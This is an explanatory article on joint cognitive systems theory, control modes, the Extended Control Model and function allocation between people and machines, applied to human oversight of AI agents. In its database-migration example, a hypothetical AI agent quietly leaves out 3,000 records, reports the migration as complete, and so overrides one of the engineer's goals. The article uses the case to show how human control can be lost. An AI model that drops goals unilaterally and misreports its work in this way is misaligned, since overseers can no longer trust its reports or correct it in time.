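# Joint cognitive systems theory and human control of AI

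## What a joint cognitive system is

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that an analyst studies as one unit, because together they keep some process under control. The process might be a nuclear reactor, a flight or a patient's breathing during surgery. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American psychologist David Woods developed the idea from the early 1980s and built a field around it that they called cognitive systems engineering. People in that field have worked mostly where mistakes can kill, first in nuclear plants and cockpits and later in hospitals. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to people who work with AI.

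### From operators to supervisors

The theory began with a change in people's jobs, as computers spread through industrial plants in the 1970s and took over more of the moment-to-moment running. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, wrote in 1986 that automation was moving people out of immediate control and into supervision, maintenance and long-term planning. Flach recounts in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* that Rasmussen also saw that designers cannot foresee everything, so an automatic system will eventually meet a situation its rules do not fit. The supervisors then have to notice the problem, diagnose it and improvise a remedy.

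Woods (1985), then at the research center of the nuclear reactor builder Westinghouse, described the same shift in terms of skill in *Cognitive Technologies*. Operators who had once needed a good eye and a steady hand now needed to monitor, plan and manage faults. Similarly, according to Harris (2013) in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, two pilots now do a job that once took four, and their role is more to manage the flight deck than to fly.

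In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the operators misread the state of the plant. Safety researchers had no good account of how trained people could be so confused about the machine they were operating. Rasmussen later cited the accident along with Bhopal, the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in India. Of the two, only Three Mile Island happened early enough to have prompted joint cognitive systems theory. Baxter (2011), in the handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, gives Three Mile Island as an example of the failures that followed when organisations deployed new technology badly.

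Bad deployment was one of three problems that Hollnagel and Woods set out to address. The others were the growing complexity of workplaces and a weakness in psychology, which usually modeled a person at work as an information processor that takes in a signal, passes it through some mental stages, and produces a response. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of Hollnagel and Woods's books, traces much of the theory to the dissatisfaction Hollnagel had felt with that model since the 1970s. Hollnagel objected that people at work look for information, guided by what they expect and what they are trying to do, rather than waiting for it to arrive.

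Hollnagel and Woods named the field and gave its first definitions in *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (1983, reprinted in 1999). Woods's 1985 article applied the argument to the expert systems of the day, programs that offered a diagnosis or a recommended decision. Two books then set out the mature version. *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005) is mainly Hollnagel's work and contains the theory. Woods led the companion book, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), which is built around practical cases.

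### A definition by function

The 1983 paper still described a cognitive system partly by its internal workings. Such a system pursues goals, manipulates symbols, and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. According to the paper, people are obviously cognitive systems, machines are "potentially if not actually", and a person and machine taken together definitely are.

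By 2005 the definition no longer mentioned symbols. As Bade quotes it, the book defines a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Entropy here means the tendency towards disorder, and an anti-entropic end is a state of order that somebody has to maintain, such as a reactor at the right temperature or an aircraft on course. Linköping University, where Hollnagel's approach became established in a research laboratory, says more simply on its web page that a cognitive system can control what it does.

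Humans, the higher animals, organisations and certain machines all meet this definition. It does not depend on neurons or on whether a machine really thinks. Hollnagel and Woods hold only that it is practical to describe these systems as if they had goals. This is a considerable advantage for studying AI, because an analyst can ask what a person and a language model accomplish together without first settling what, if anything, goes on inside the model.

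A joint cognitive system consists of two or more systems, at least one of them cognitive. For Baxter, a person alone is a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person using an artefact (anything designed for a purpose) is a joint cognitive system, as are two people with no machine. The component systems can also be large. *Work with Technology: Some Fundamental Issues*, a chapter in a book that Hollnagel co-edited, counts a whole train or computer network as the "machine" and a team of air traffic controllers as the "man".

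The definition is wide enough to include a person using a pair of scissors, so practitioners narrow it by choosing cases worth analysing. Baxter lists three features they look for, any one of which is enough: getting a response from the system takes more than one simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events move at a pace the user does not set, which makes time scarce. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and uses tools without a person directing each step, will often have all three.

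### Why "joint" and not "interacting"

Hollnagel and Woods write of "co-agency", meaning people and machines acting together, where most engineers would write of "human-machine interaction". "Interaction" suggests two complete, separate parties that communicate, so an analyst who starts there will study the screen layout, alarms and buttons they communicate through. Hollnagel and Woods start from the combination of people and machines, because the combination determines whether the process stays under control.

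Harris gives an example from a flight deck. The weather radar display shows a storm ahead, and the first officer sees it and starts working out another route. Before the first officer says anything, the captain notices this activity, realises that the storm is a threat, and begins a diversion. The radar's output is input to the first officer, whose behaviour is in turn input to the captain. A study of how either pilot used the display would miss how the aircraft came to turn.

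Woods had made the general point in 1985 with a comparison to Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive whole patterns and not just their elements. He argued that a decision system is more than the sum of its human and machine parts, and that how those parts fit together is critical to its performance. Woods wanted "system" to mean the person and the program together, and "effective" to mean that the two did better than either could alone. The builders of expert systems took the "system" to be the program and called it effective if its answers were usually correct. By Woods's standard, an excellent program can be part of a poor system, and he noted that a badly coupled pair may even do worse than the machine alone.

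A machine can also be part of a joint system in different ways. In the 2005 book, as Bade reports, an artefact can amplify what a person does, like an extension of the body, so that the operator experiences the process through it. It can instead interpret, standing between the operator and the process and handling all communication between them. The operator then comes to know the machine's picture of the world and may know little else. Hollnagel and Woods preferred amplification and suspected that more sophisticated computers would push people towards relying on interpretation. A program that reads a hundred documents and produces a summary is an interpreter in this sense, even if the summary is useful.

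Harris favours the joint cognitive systems approach but sees "almost a fundamental contradiction" in designing a system as a whole, because engineers have to break it into components and specify how those connect. The theory is more useful for deciding what to judge than for deciding which part to build first.

### Where the system ends

Treating the whole system as the unit of analysis means deciding what the whole includes. The boundary depends on the purpose of the system and the focus of the analysis, so it need not match the walls of the control room or the skin of the aircraft. Hollnagel and Woods give a working rule in their 2005 book. A thing belongs inside the joint cognitive system if it matters to the system's ability to keep control and the system can effectively control it. If it matters but the system cannot effectively control it, it belongs to the environment. Analysts can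 usually leave out things that have no bearing on control.

If a crew's purpose is to bring one airliner safely to its destination, the pilots and the aircraft form the joint system, because the aircraft matters to that purpose and the crew can control it. The autopilot and weather radar are part of this system. Air traffic control also matters a great deal, but it belongs to the environment because the crew cannot control it. Pilots can ask for a different altitude, and the controller can refuse. The weather is also part of the environment.

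If the purpose is instead to keep all the aircraft in a region safely apart, the joint system grows to include the controllers, the crews they direct, and the aircraft those crews fly. The weather stays outside however widely the analyst draws the boundary, because nobody can control it, but the radar that detects a thunderstorm was inside from the beginning. Hollnagel compared these nested systems to the skins of an onion. As Harris explains the comparison, the choice of skin depends on what the analyst wants to study.

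The boundary can also shift when the work changes. *Flight Decks and Free Flight* (Hollnagel, 2007) examined a proposal to let crews choose their own routes with much less direction from the ground. Most human factors research had focused on how this would affect the pilots. Hollnagel argued that the change would alter the structure of the work, including the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control, and that researchers needed to understand those effects before studying pilot performance.

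"Effectively" is a matter of degree, so competent analysts could disagree about how to apply the rule. A crew has some influence over a controller, for example, but it may not be clear whether that influence is enough. It helps to state the purpose of the analysis first and then apply the rule to each item. With AI, the boundary also depends on the purpose. For a programmer who uses an AI agent, the agent is normally inside the system. The company that trained the underlying model is outside, because it can change the model overnight and the programmer can't stop it. For an analyst who studies the company, both the model and the people who train it are inside.

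### The human-AI version

The theory now has two readings, the functional one set out so far and another from the human factors researcher Wei Xu and his colleagues, who call their framework human-AI joint cognitive systems. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, places their framework in the tradition of human-computer interaction. A group around Michael Rayo instead builds directly on cognitive systems engineering and studies what it calls joint activity.

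In *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2023), the joint system consists of two cognitive agents, a human and an AI. The paper describes both agents using the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will come next. The AI half of the model copies the architecture of the human half. The two agents share goals, trust, decisions and control through an interface, but the human leads and has "ultimate authority".

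Xu and Gao apply this idea to cars. The standard classification of automated driving ranks cars by what the machine can do, on six levels from fully manual to fully automatic. Xu and Gao argue that in practice this leaves the driver supervising a machine, a role they consider unsustainable. They propose that the driver and car drive together, passing tasks between them as conditions change. The human would lead in every vehicle up to level 4, where the car can drive itself under limited conditions. Even at level 5, the human would remain the final controller in an emergency, perhaps by remote link.

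Xu and Gao's insistence on human leadership responds to Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who had warned that designers who think of AI as a teammate may end up taking control away from people. He preferred the term "super tools". Following a 2021 report from the US National Academies, Xu and Gao reply that teammates need not be equals, since human teams have captains. Xu (2025) keeps this position in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, describing mutual trust and awareness while people keep the authority to decide. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026), written in Chinese, calls human and AI partners of equal cognitive standing and in the same passage gives the human the dominant role and the final decision.

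Both readings treat the team as the thing to study, but they differ on whether the AI must be a cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods require only one cognitive system in the team, so whether the AI counts as a second matters little to them. Xu's framework requires two, and it includes an information-processing model of each, the kind of model Hollnagel had wanted to get away from. Its AI partner is also partly an aspiration. *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)* (2023) concedes that current systems are not fully collaborative but defends the label on the grounds that it encourages better ones. Xu and Gao's framework is conceptual and still needs to be tried out in various domains, and they report no experiment that tests it.

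The largest difference concerns who is in charge. Xu's framework stipulates that the human leads. The functional definition concerns whether the process stays in order and leaves open which part keeps it there. In an early paper on technology and philosophy, Hollnagel and Lind defined the control problem in the same terms whether the decision-maker was a human operator, a computer or the two together, and remarked that the shared case raised some interesting philosophical problems. More recently, Lundberg and Johansson have proposed a Joint Control Framework for describing episodes in which control passes back and forth between people and machines.

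*Joint control* means that people and machines together keep the process within its goals, whichever of them is steering. *Human control* means that people set the goals, can tell whether they are being met, and can change course in time. A system can have both, as a well-flown airliner usually does, but it can also have joint control without human control.

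## How a joint system keeps control and loses it

A joint system keeps a process within its goals by countering whatever would push it out. For example, a crew and its autopilot counter a gust by moving the controls slightly, and a closed runway by diverting to another airport. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on how well any such system can do this. Hollnagel and Woods drew on his idea of regulation in their models of control.

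### Enough responses for the disturbances

Ashby called his limit the law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of distinct states a thing can take. Heylighen and Joslyn explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* that a control system with more available actions can compensate for more disturbances.

Suppose a plant can have 12 kinds of fault and its operators have three responses. Suppose also that the same response to two different faults always leads to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one fault, so at most three faults can end in that outcome. The 12 faults must therefore end in at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least nine of the faults will end in an unacceptable one, however skilled the operators are. The operators would need 12 responses to bring every fault to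 the same outcome.

Ashby measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes. Using logarithms to base 2, the example gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which corresponds to four outcomes.

Some disturbances die out without any response. A large tank of water warms so slowly that a brief surge of heat hardly matters. Heylighen and Joslyn subtract a further term, K, for this buffering. If buffering in the plant made the faults equivalent in pairs, K would be one bit and the minimum would fall from four outcomes to two. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the common version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, because that version leaves out K. A bacterium has only two actions, moving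 at random more often or less often, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment.

The law gives a best case. Operators with three responses will end up with more than four possible outcomes if they can't tell which fault has occurred, so a regulator needs information as well as options. Adding a machine to a joint system may add many responses, but they help only if someone or something in the system can recognise when to use each one.

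Ashby also distinguished the regulator from the controller who sets its target. If a regulator can produce any outcome on demand and hold it against every disturbance, whoever chooses the target completely controls the result. This distinction matters when the regulator is an AI agent.

### The control cycle

Requisite variety concerns the responses a system has. Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model, published in 1993 and usually shortened to COCOM, describes how the system chooses among them. It is a cycle with three steps:

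1. The system's current understanding of the situation leads to an action.
2. The action, together with outside events, changes the process and produces feedback.
3. The feedback changes the understanding, which leads to the next action.

Pilots on a final approach, for example, believe the aircraft is stable and make small corrections to keep it so. The wind shifts, and the airspeed and flight path drift despite their corrections. The pilots see this on their instruments, conclude that the approach is no longer stable, and climb away. Hollnagel based the cycle on the work of the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Because expectations guide what people look for, a mistaken understanding can last for several turns of the cycle.

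Hollnagel also separated competence from control. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues (2001), in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe competence as the actions a person can carry out and the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that can guide those actions. Control is how the person chooses among them. Two pilots may fly in an orderly way at noon and a disorderly way an hour later, even though their competence hasn't changed.

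The model sorts this orderliness into four control modes. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, reproduce the features that Hollnagel and Woods gave each one:

| Control mode | Goals | Time people feel they have | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
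| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

An airline operations manager's work can range widely across these modes. Feigh and Pritchett, in *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, studied managers who oversee large regions or fleets, often with 40 to 50 departures an hour. On a day with few disruptions, a manager might consult colleagues, work out several ways to limit the delays, and compare them. On a busy travel day with major disruptions, the same manager might simply run the whole fleet an hour behind schedule.

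Feigh and Pritchett concluded that the managers needed different software in different modes. A strategic manager can ask a program for the best schedule by several measures and compare the results. An opportunistic manager has no time to describe the problem to the program or check its answer, so a better tool is a display that identifies the flight in most trouble and lets the manager delay or cancel it with one click. They wanted the software to switch by itself but had found no outward sign that reliably showed which mode a manager was in, so they planned to let the managers switch it themselves.

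Lindbom and colleagues point out that Hollnagel and Woods treated no mode in the table as better in itself, because the right one depends on the situation. For example, pilots with a surging engine should pull back the thrust from habit before they compare any options. Earlier, in 1993, Hollnagel had called the strategic mode the ideal to strive for.

### Running out of time

A system moves between modes mainly because of how much time people believe they have. According to Lindbom and colleagues, people who are short of time look for less information and take the first acceptable option instead of comparing several. They can no longer assess the situation well enough to pick the right procedure, and a loud alarm can distract them from their task. Eventually they pursue a single basic goal, such as staying alive.

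In each turn of the cycle, the system has to evaluate what has happened, choose a response, and carry it out. In the limiting case, these steps together take longer than the time available, and the system loses control because it is responding to a situation that has already changed. A later calculation expresses this condition in seconds for drivers and pilots who have to take over from automation.

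The scrambled mode can reinforce itself. Stanton and colleagues explain that a wrong action in this mode uses up time and leaves the goal further away, so the person feels even more rushed. A correct action brings the goal closer, makes more time seem available, and moves the person back towards an orderly mode. Control also depends on the speed of the process, the person's competence, help from the organisation, and the design of the controls. People can also misjudge how much time they have, and then rush unnecessarily or spend time planning when they need to act.

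Stanton and colleagues ran the first independent test of the model. They had 24 teams of four, mostly students, each run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each member looked after one area, and the team had to keep the pressure between 10 and 38 bar as cheaply as possible while demand changed without warning. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to a control mode. A second researcher independently coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes correlated at 0.79.

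Hollnagel had predicted that people would move through the modes in order, and 275 of the 280 changes of mode were to a neighbouring one. Three of the five exceptions were jumps from tactical to scrambled, which Hollnagel's model arguably allows. The teams often recovered, with 127 changes towards more orderly control and 153 towards less.

This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. The four modes are bands on a continuous scale, so whatever caused the changes, most would be between neighbouring modes. The researchers also measured the modes but not how much time people felt they had, so the experiment could not show that time was the cause. A comparison between the teams is more informative. Teams whose members sat in one room spent more time in the tactical mode, while teams whose members sat apart and used a three-dimensional picture of the network spent more time in the scrambled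 mode. How easily people can coordinate seems to affect how orderly their control is.

### Four loops at once

A single cycle is too simple a model for most work, because people pursue several goals at once. A driver may be staying in lane, overtaking a lorry, and keeping an eye on the fuel and the time of arrival. Earlier models of driving had several levels but placed control at only one of them at a time, so they also had to include an explanation of how control switched between levels. Hollnagel's Extended Control Model (ECOM) instead has four cycles that run simultaneously.

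Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau (2003), in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, worked the four layers out for a driver and a car in a project at Saab Automobile:

- *Targeting* sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as arriving by six. It takes a few minutes, mostly before the journey.
- *Monitoring* follows the state of the car and its surroundings, including location, traffic, signs and hazards, and produces the plans. It continues for anything from ten minutes to the whole trip.
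- *Regulating* turns the plans into target speeds, positions and manoeuvres, each lasting between a second and a minute.
- *Tracking* keeps the car at the chosen speed and position through corrections that take less than a second. Skilled drivers hardly notice they are making them.

Goals pass down through these layers, and feedback usually passes up. The lowest layer works almost entirely by feedback, correcting errors after they appear. The highest works mainly by anticipation, since a driver has to choose a destination before setting off.

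Disturbances travel along the same links. A driver who suddenly has to arrive earlier may change the plan and then take more risks when overtaking. In the other direction, a safety system that brakes the car disturbs the regulating layer, and a large disturbance can upset monitoring as well. Hollnagel and colleagues consider a driver and car to be in control if nothing unexpected happens, or if the driver and car can avoid the unwanted outcomes when something does. Effective control requires this on all four layers at once, so keeping the car in its lane is not enough if it is heading to the wrong town.

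The number of layers in the model is a matter of convenience. Hollnagel and Woods considered it crucial to have several layers, but not to have exactly four.

### An engineer, an agent and a database

The layers also fit office work. Suppose an engineer at an online shop has to move the customer database to a new server with an AI agent's help. The engineer does the targeting by setting the goals that every customer record must arrive intact, the shop can be offline for at most an hour, and the move must be finished by Sunday night. The engineer also does the monitoring, which means planning the order in which the tables will move, following their progress, and judging whether the plan still makes sense.

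The agent does the regulating and tracking. It decides how many records to copy at a time and reduces the number if the old server slows down. It then copies the records, compares the counts on the two servers, and recopies any missing records.

The goal that every record must arrive intact passes down through the layers. The engineer turns it into a rule that each table must pass a check before the next one starts, and the agent applies that rule by comparing counts after every batch of 5,000 records. Feedback passes back up. The agent can fix a few mismatched counts itself, but if they keep appearing it has to use smaller batches, which slows the copying. The engineer sees the move falling behind, changes the plan and, if that isn't enough, reconsiders the Sunday deadline.

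The agent does nearly all the work here, but it is under human control as long as the engineer has time to change course. There may not always be time, because the agent's loops take fractions of a second and the engineer's take minutes. An agent that began overwriting good records could ruin thousands before the engineer next looked at the progress report.

Now suppose the agent finds 3,000 old records with addresses that the new database rejects. Repairing them would take until Monday. The agent leaves them out, finishes on Sunday, and reports that the move is complete. It has made a targeting decision by giving up one of the engineer's goals to meet another.

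The lower loops run as smoothly as before. The counts on the two servers match because the agent now compares them against a shorter list. The engineer sees that the move finished on schedule and has no reason to step in. Ashby's distinction between regulator and controller explains the difficulty, because the better the agent is at reaching its targets, the more the result depends on who chose them. The engineer has lost some control even though every loop is working.

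An agent can take over another layer of control gradually and without announcing it. In 2003 Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope for automating a car as high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. An AI agent that works through a long task from a one-line request has to make its own plan, so it starts at the monitoring layer. It can easily move into targeting, because planning usually involves choosing which goal to favour when two conflict. Control of a layer can also pass from one party to another during a job, and Lundberg and Johansson's framework includes a notation for recording such shifts.

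### Crews facing the unexpected

*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of both models in a cockpit. The study analysed professional airline crews in a full-flight research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, 12 of them flying a Boeing 747 and 10 an Airbus A330. It treated the two pilots and the aircraft's automation as one joint cognitive system.

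The 747 crews were nearing the end of a long flight. The wind increased and shifted during the final approach, and poor visibility forced every crew to abandon the landing and climb away. During the climb the autopilot stopped following the heading the pilots had set, a subtle failure that required them to fly by hand. Birds then struck the aircraft. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled until the pilots reduced their thrust. The crews could either return to the airfield at once or first stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the problems.

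The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted what each crew said and did into the four layers. Considering another airport counted as targeting, replanning the flight path as monitoring, setting a value on the autopilot as regulating, and moving the thrust levers by hand as tracking. Three raters developed the scheme on two crews, trying three and five layers before agreeing on four. They then applied it to the other crews.

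Two of the raters also assigned each crew a control mode for each phase of the flight. They based the mode on how much time the crew seemed to feel it had, how it evaluated outcomes, and how it chose actions. They did not use the number of goals as a main indicator because they had trouble defining it in practice.

Three industry experts separately scored the crews on the share of desirable actions they carried out. There were seven for handling the engines, such as pulling back the thrust on the surging ones, and eight for the second approach, such as not landing with a tailwind. Woltjer and colleagues then compared modes and scores for nine of the 12 crews, chosen from the lower and higher ends of the experts' scores:

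| Crew | Mode, engines | Expert score | Mode, second approach | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled to opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical to strategic | 71% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
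| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, partly tactical | 57% | Strategic, then tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, then strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic, then scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 13% |

The better crews kept moving between layers. A procedure prompted a decision at the monitoring layer, the pilots discussed how to carry it out, and one of them acted. They then considered what the result meant for the plan and, when necessary, the goal. Crew 6 evaluated, acted, evaluated and acted again, and finished with a recap. Crew 10 gained time before working through its procedures.

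In the weaker crews, these links broke. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without reaching a decision, until too little time remained to act. Crew 12 acted at once with little evaluation, then turned towards the runway early, which left it short of time. Crew 11 recovered. Its pilots were poorly coordinated while handling the engines, but before the second approach they gave themselves more time and began to plan further ahead, and their score rose from 29% to 75%.

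The modes and the expert scores agree fairly well. For the engines, all three crews that the raters placed in the tactical mode or higher scored at least 57%, and only one of the other six did. On the second approach, the three crews that reached the strategic mode had the three highest scores. Exceptions include crew 2, which scored 63% on the second approach in a mostly opportunistic mode. Woltjer and colleagues plotted the comparison but ran no statistical test, because the steps on each measure are not equal in size. For example, a crew gets one point for running the landing checklist and one for assessing the runway, however much each contributed to safety.

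There are other reasons to be cautious about the agreement. The crews came from the two ends of the scores, and a match would be harder to find among those in the middle. The two analyses also partly overlap in content. Woltjer and colleagues treat them as independent, and different people did produce them, but the experts gave points for reviewing options and assessing the runway, and such behaviour also leads a rater to call a crew tactical or strategic.

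The coding is more useful for explaining a score than for confirming it. Crews 5 and 11 both scored 29% on the engines, but one talked without acting and the other acted without coordinating, so an instructor would want to correct different things in each.

The A330 crews instead had to decide where to land. About nine minutes after takeoff from Amsterdam, the oil in engine 2 began to overheat, and crews that did nothing for two minutes got a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then caused a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and made the automatic thrust control unreliable. The manuals did not cover this last failure, because the scenario's designers had invented it. Returning to Amsterdam had operational advantages, but a storm was approaching and other airports had better weather.

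The analysis covers nine of these crews in detail. Four diverted to Brussels, four landed at Amsterdam, and one tried Amsterdam twice before going to Brussels. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, crews that landed at Brussels devoted 76% of their activities to planning, compared with 52% for crews that landed at Amsterdam. The Amsterdam crews did a lot of planning later, but some got stuck on immediate matters such as the engines and the descent, and discussed where to land only when they were close to the storm. Others chose Amsterdam quickly, on little information, without considering anywhere else. The crews that did well gathered information about the whole flight early and took much less time to decide.

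The experts gave the four crews that went straight to Brussels between four and six points out of six for anticipation, and gave the other five crews two or three. But one of the six points was for not landing at Amsterdam, so the choice of airport helped to determine the score. Without that point, the Brussels crews have between three and five out of five, and the others still have two or three. The Brussels crews still tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap at three.

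Woltjer and colleagues also found their patterns partly by adjusting the method as they went. They split planning into short-term and long-term, plotted the two, and saw no clear pattern. They found the four strategies they report only after reading the crews' decisions more closely. This is a reasonable way to explore 22 complicated flights, but the strategies need testing on new crews before anyone relies on them.

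The coding also cannot show that moving between layers made the crews perform better. More capable pilots might both revisit their goals more often and handle engines better, without one causing the other. Woltjer and colleagues recommend more training with surprises and multiple failures, and the results led to "flexible procedures" for such situations. A trial could test whether the habit itself helps by teaching some crews to return regularly to their goals and comparing them with crews that had ordinary training.

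## How work is divided between people and machines

Before an engineer and an AI agent move a database together, someone has to decide which parts of the job the agent will do. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. They have argued since 1951 about how to do it, and some now think it is the wrong question to start with.

### Lists and levels

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the time. According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, its 11 statements were roughly these:

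| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
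| Judgment | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and leave the rest to people. Fitts's group was more careful and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Some entries, including long-term storage, would now belong in the opposite column. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". A 1997 review nevertheless found that practitioners used the list or a variant of it more than any other allocation method.

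The list gives a yes or no for each task. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the steps in between, for people controlling undersea robots from a distance. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated their levels of automation in 2000:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
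5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. It acts and takes no account of the person.

The 2000 paper also separated four kinds of function: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can have a different level of automation for each.

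For example, an engineer and an AI agent might have to fix how an online shop rounds prices, because its invoices sometimes differ by a penny from the total in the customer's basket. A designer working from Fitts's list would give the agent the searching, the repetitive edits and the test runs, and leave the engineer to judge the result. The levels allow a more precise division. The agent might gather and analyse information unsupervised, then recommend one fix (level 4). It would install the fix only if the engineer accepted an approval prompt (level 5), which is a request to accept or reject an action before the agent takes it.

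Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how such a choice affects the person, such as through workload, awareness and loss of skill, and then how reliable the machine is and what the consequences of mistakes would be. If wrong prices would be expensive, the designer could lower the automation of the deciding function to level 3, so that the engineer chooses among several fixes.

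### The argument against substitution

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that allocation by comparison can't work. (MABA-MABA is a nickname for Fitts's list, from "men are better at, machines are better at".) Their target was substitution, the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The argument has four steps:

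1. Comparing people with machines task by task makes sense only if the work stays the same whoever does it.
2. A machine that takes over a task needs somebody to instruct it, watch it and coordinate its work with everyone else's. These tasks did not exist before.
3. The new tasks call for different skills, and people change their routines to fit the machine.
4. What remains is therefore a different job from the old one minus a task, and the designer's comparison was about a job that no longer exists.

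Dekker and Woods concluded that refining the lists would not help. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

In the online shop, the engineer who used to write the fix now has to describe the fault precisely enough for the agent to act on it, track the agent's progress, read unfamiliar code, and make sure no colleague is editing the same files. This may still take less time than writing the fix, but the argument depends only on the job being different.

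The argument depends mostly on step 2, which has good support. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes a belief in military circles that automation needs fewer people and less training, when in practice it gives operators more to monitor. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues) reproduces a table of such disappointments. For example, automation that was supposed to free people's attention gave them more activities to follow, and often created the extra work at the wrong moment. Organisations also tend to use up any time a machine saves by demanding more or faster work.

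The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal near Nantucket in 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The satellite receiver had lost its signal, and the autopilot kept steering by an estimated position. The officers' job had changed from working out the ship's position to checking equipment that did so. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstruct the grounding from the crew's perspective. They contrast the quantitative benefits promised for automation, such as fewer errors and less work, with its qualitative effects on what people do.

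### The dispute over levels

Bradshaw, Woods and their co-authors extended the criticism to levels of automation. They argue that the scale combines two properties, though a single number can't describe both. Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness is what it is free to do without outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because the consequences of failure were so serious that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. An AI agent with full access to a live payment system that it understands poorly is more self-directed than self-sufficient.

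Bradshaw and colleagues also object that real work involves many functions at once, each of which may be divided differently. They cite a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon to stop debating definitions of levels. But the board was partly objecting to misuse of Sheridan's scale, which it said people had misread as assigning one level to a whole vehicle and as a ladder for developers to climb.

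The human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley each replied to the critics in 2018. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises their case: levels of automation define "semi-autonomous" by showing how people and machines can share a function, they help predict human performance, they can change during the work, and designers have to make decisions about them anyway. The report says these replies refute the critics, but Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it.

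The replies about sharing and change are convincing. Parasuraman and colleagues had already allowed a different level of automation for each function, and a designer using the scale can change the level halfway through a job.

Prediction matters more, and the defenders have experimental evidence about it. Researchers varied the level of automation in simulated tasks and measured how well people performed. Machines that helped people gather and combine information did the most good and the least harm. When machines handled a function from start to finish, people were least aware of what was happening and most vulnerable to the machine's errors. Intermediate levels of automation improved awareness, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

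These results also support Dekker and Woods. If machines could simply substitute for people, automating one part of a job would not affect how well the person does the rest, so the level of automation would not predict that performance. Levels are useful for describing a division of work and studying its effects, as their defenders have shown, but the critics have shown that choosing a level doesn't finish the design, because the choice creates work that the scale doesn't list.

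The critics were less clear about what designers should do instead. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories about how people and machines complement each other lack guidance on whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. They also defend Fitts's 1951 report, which urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down. The report also predicted that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying by hand.

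### Designing for interdependence

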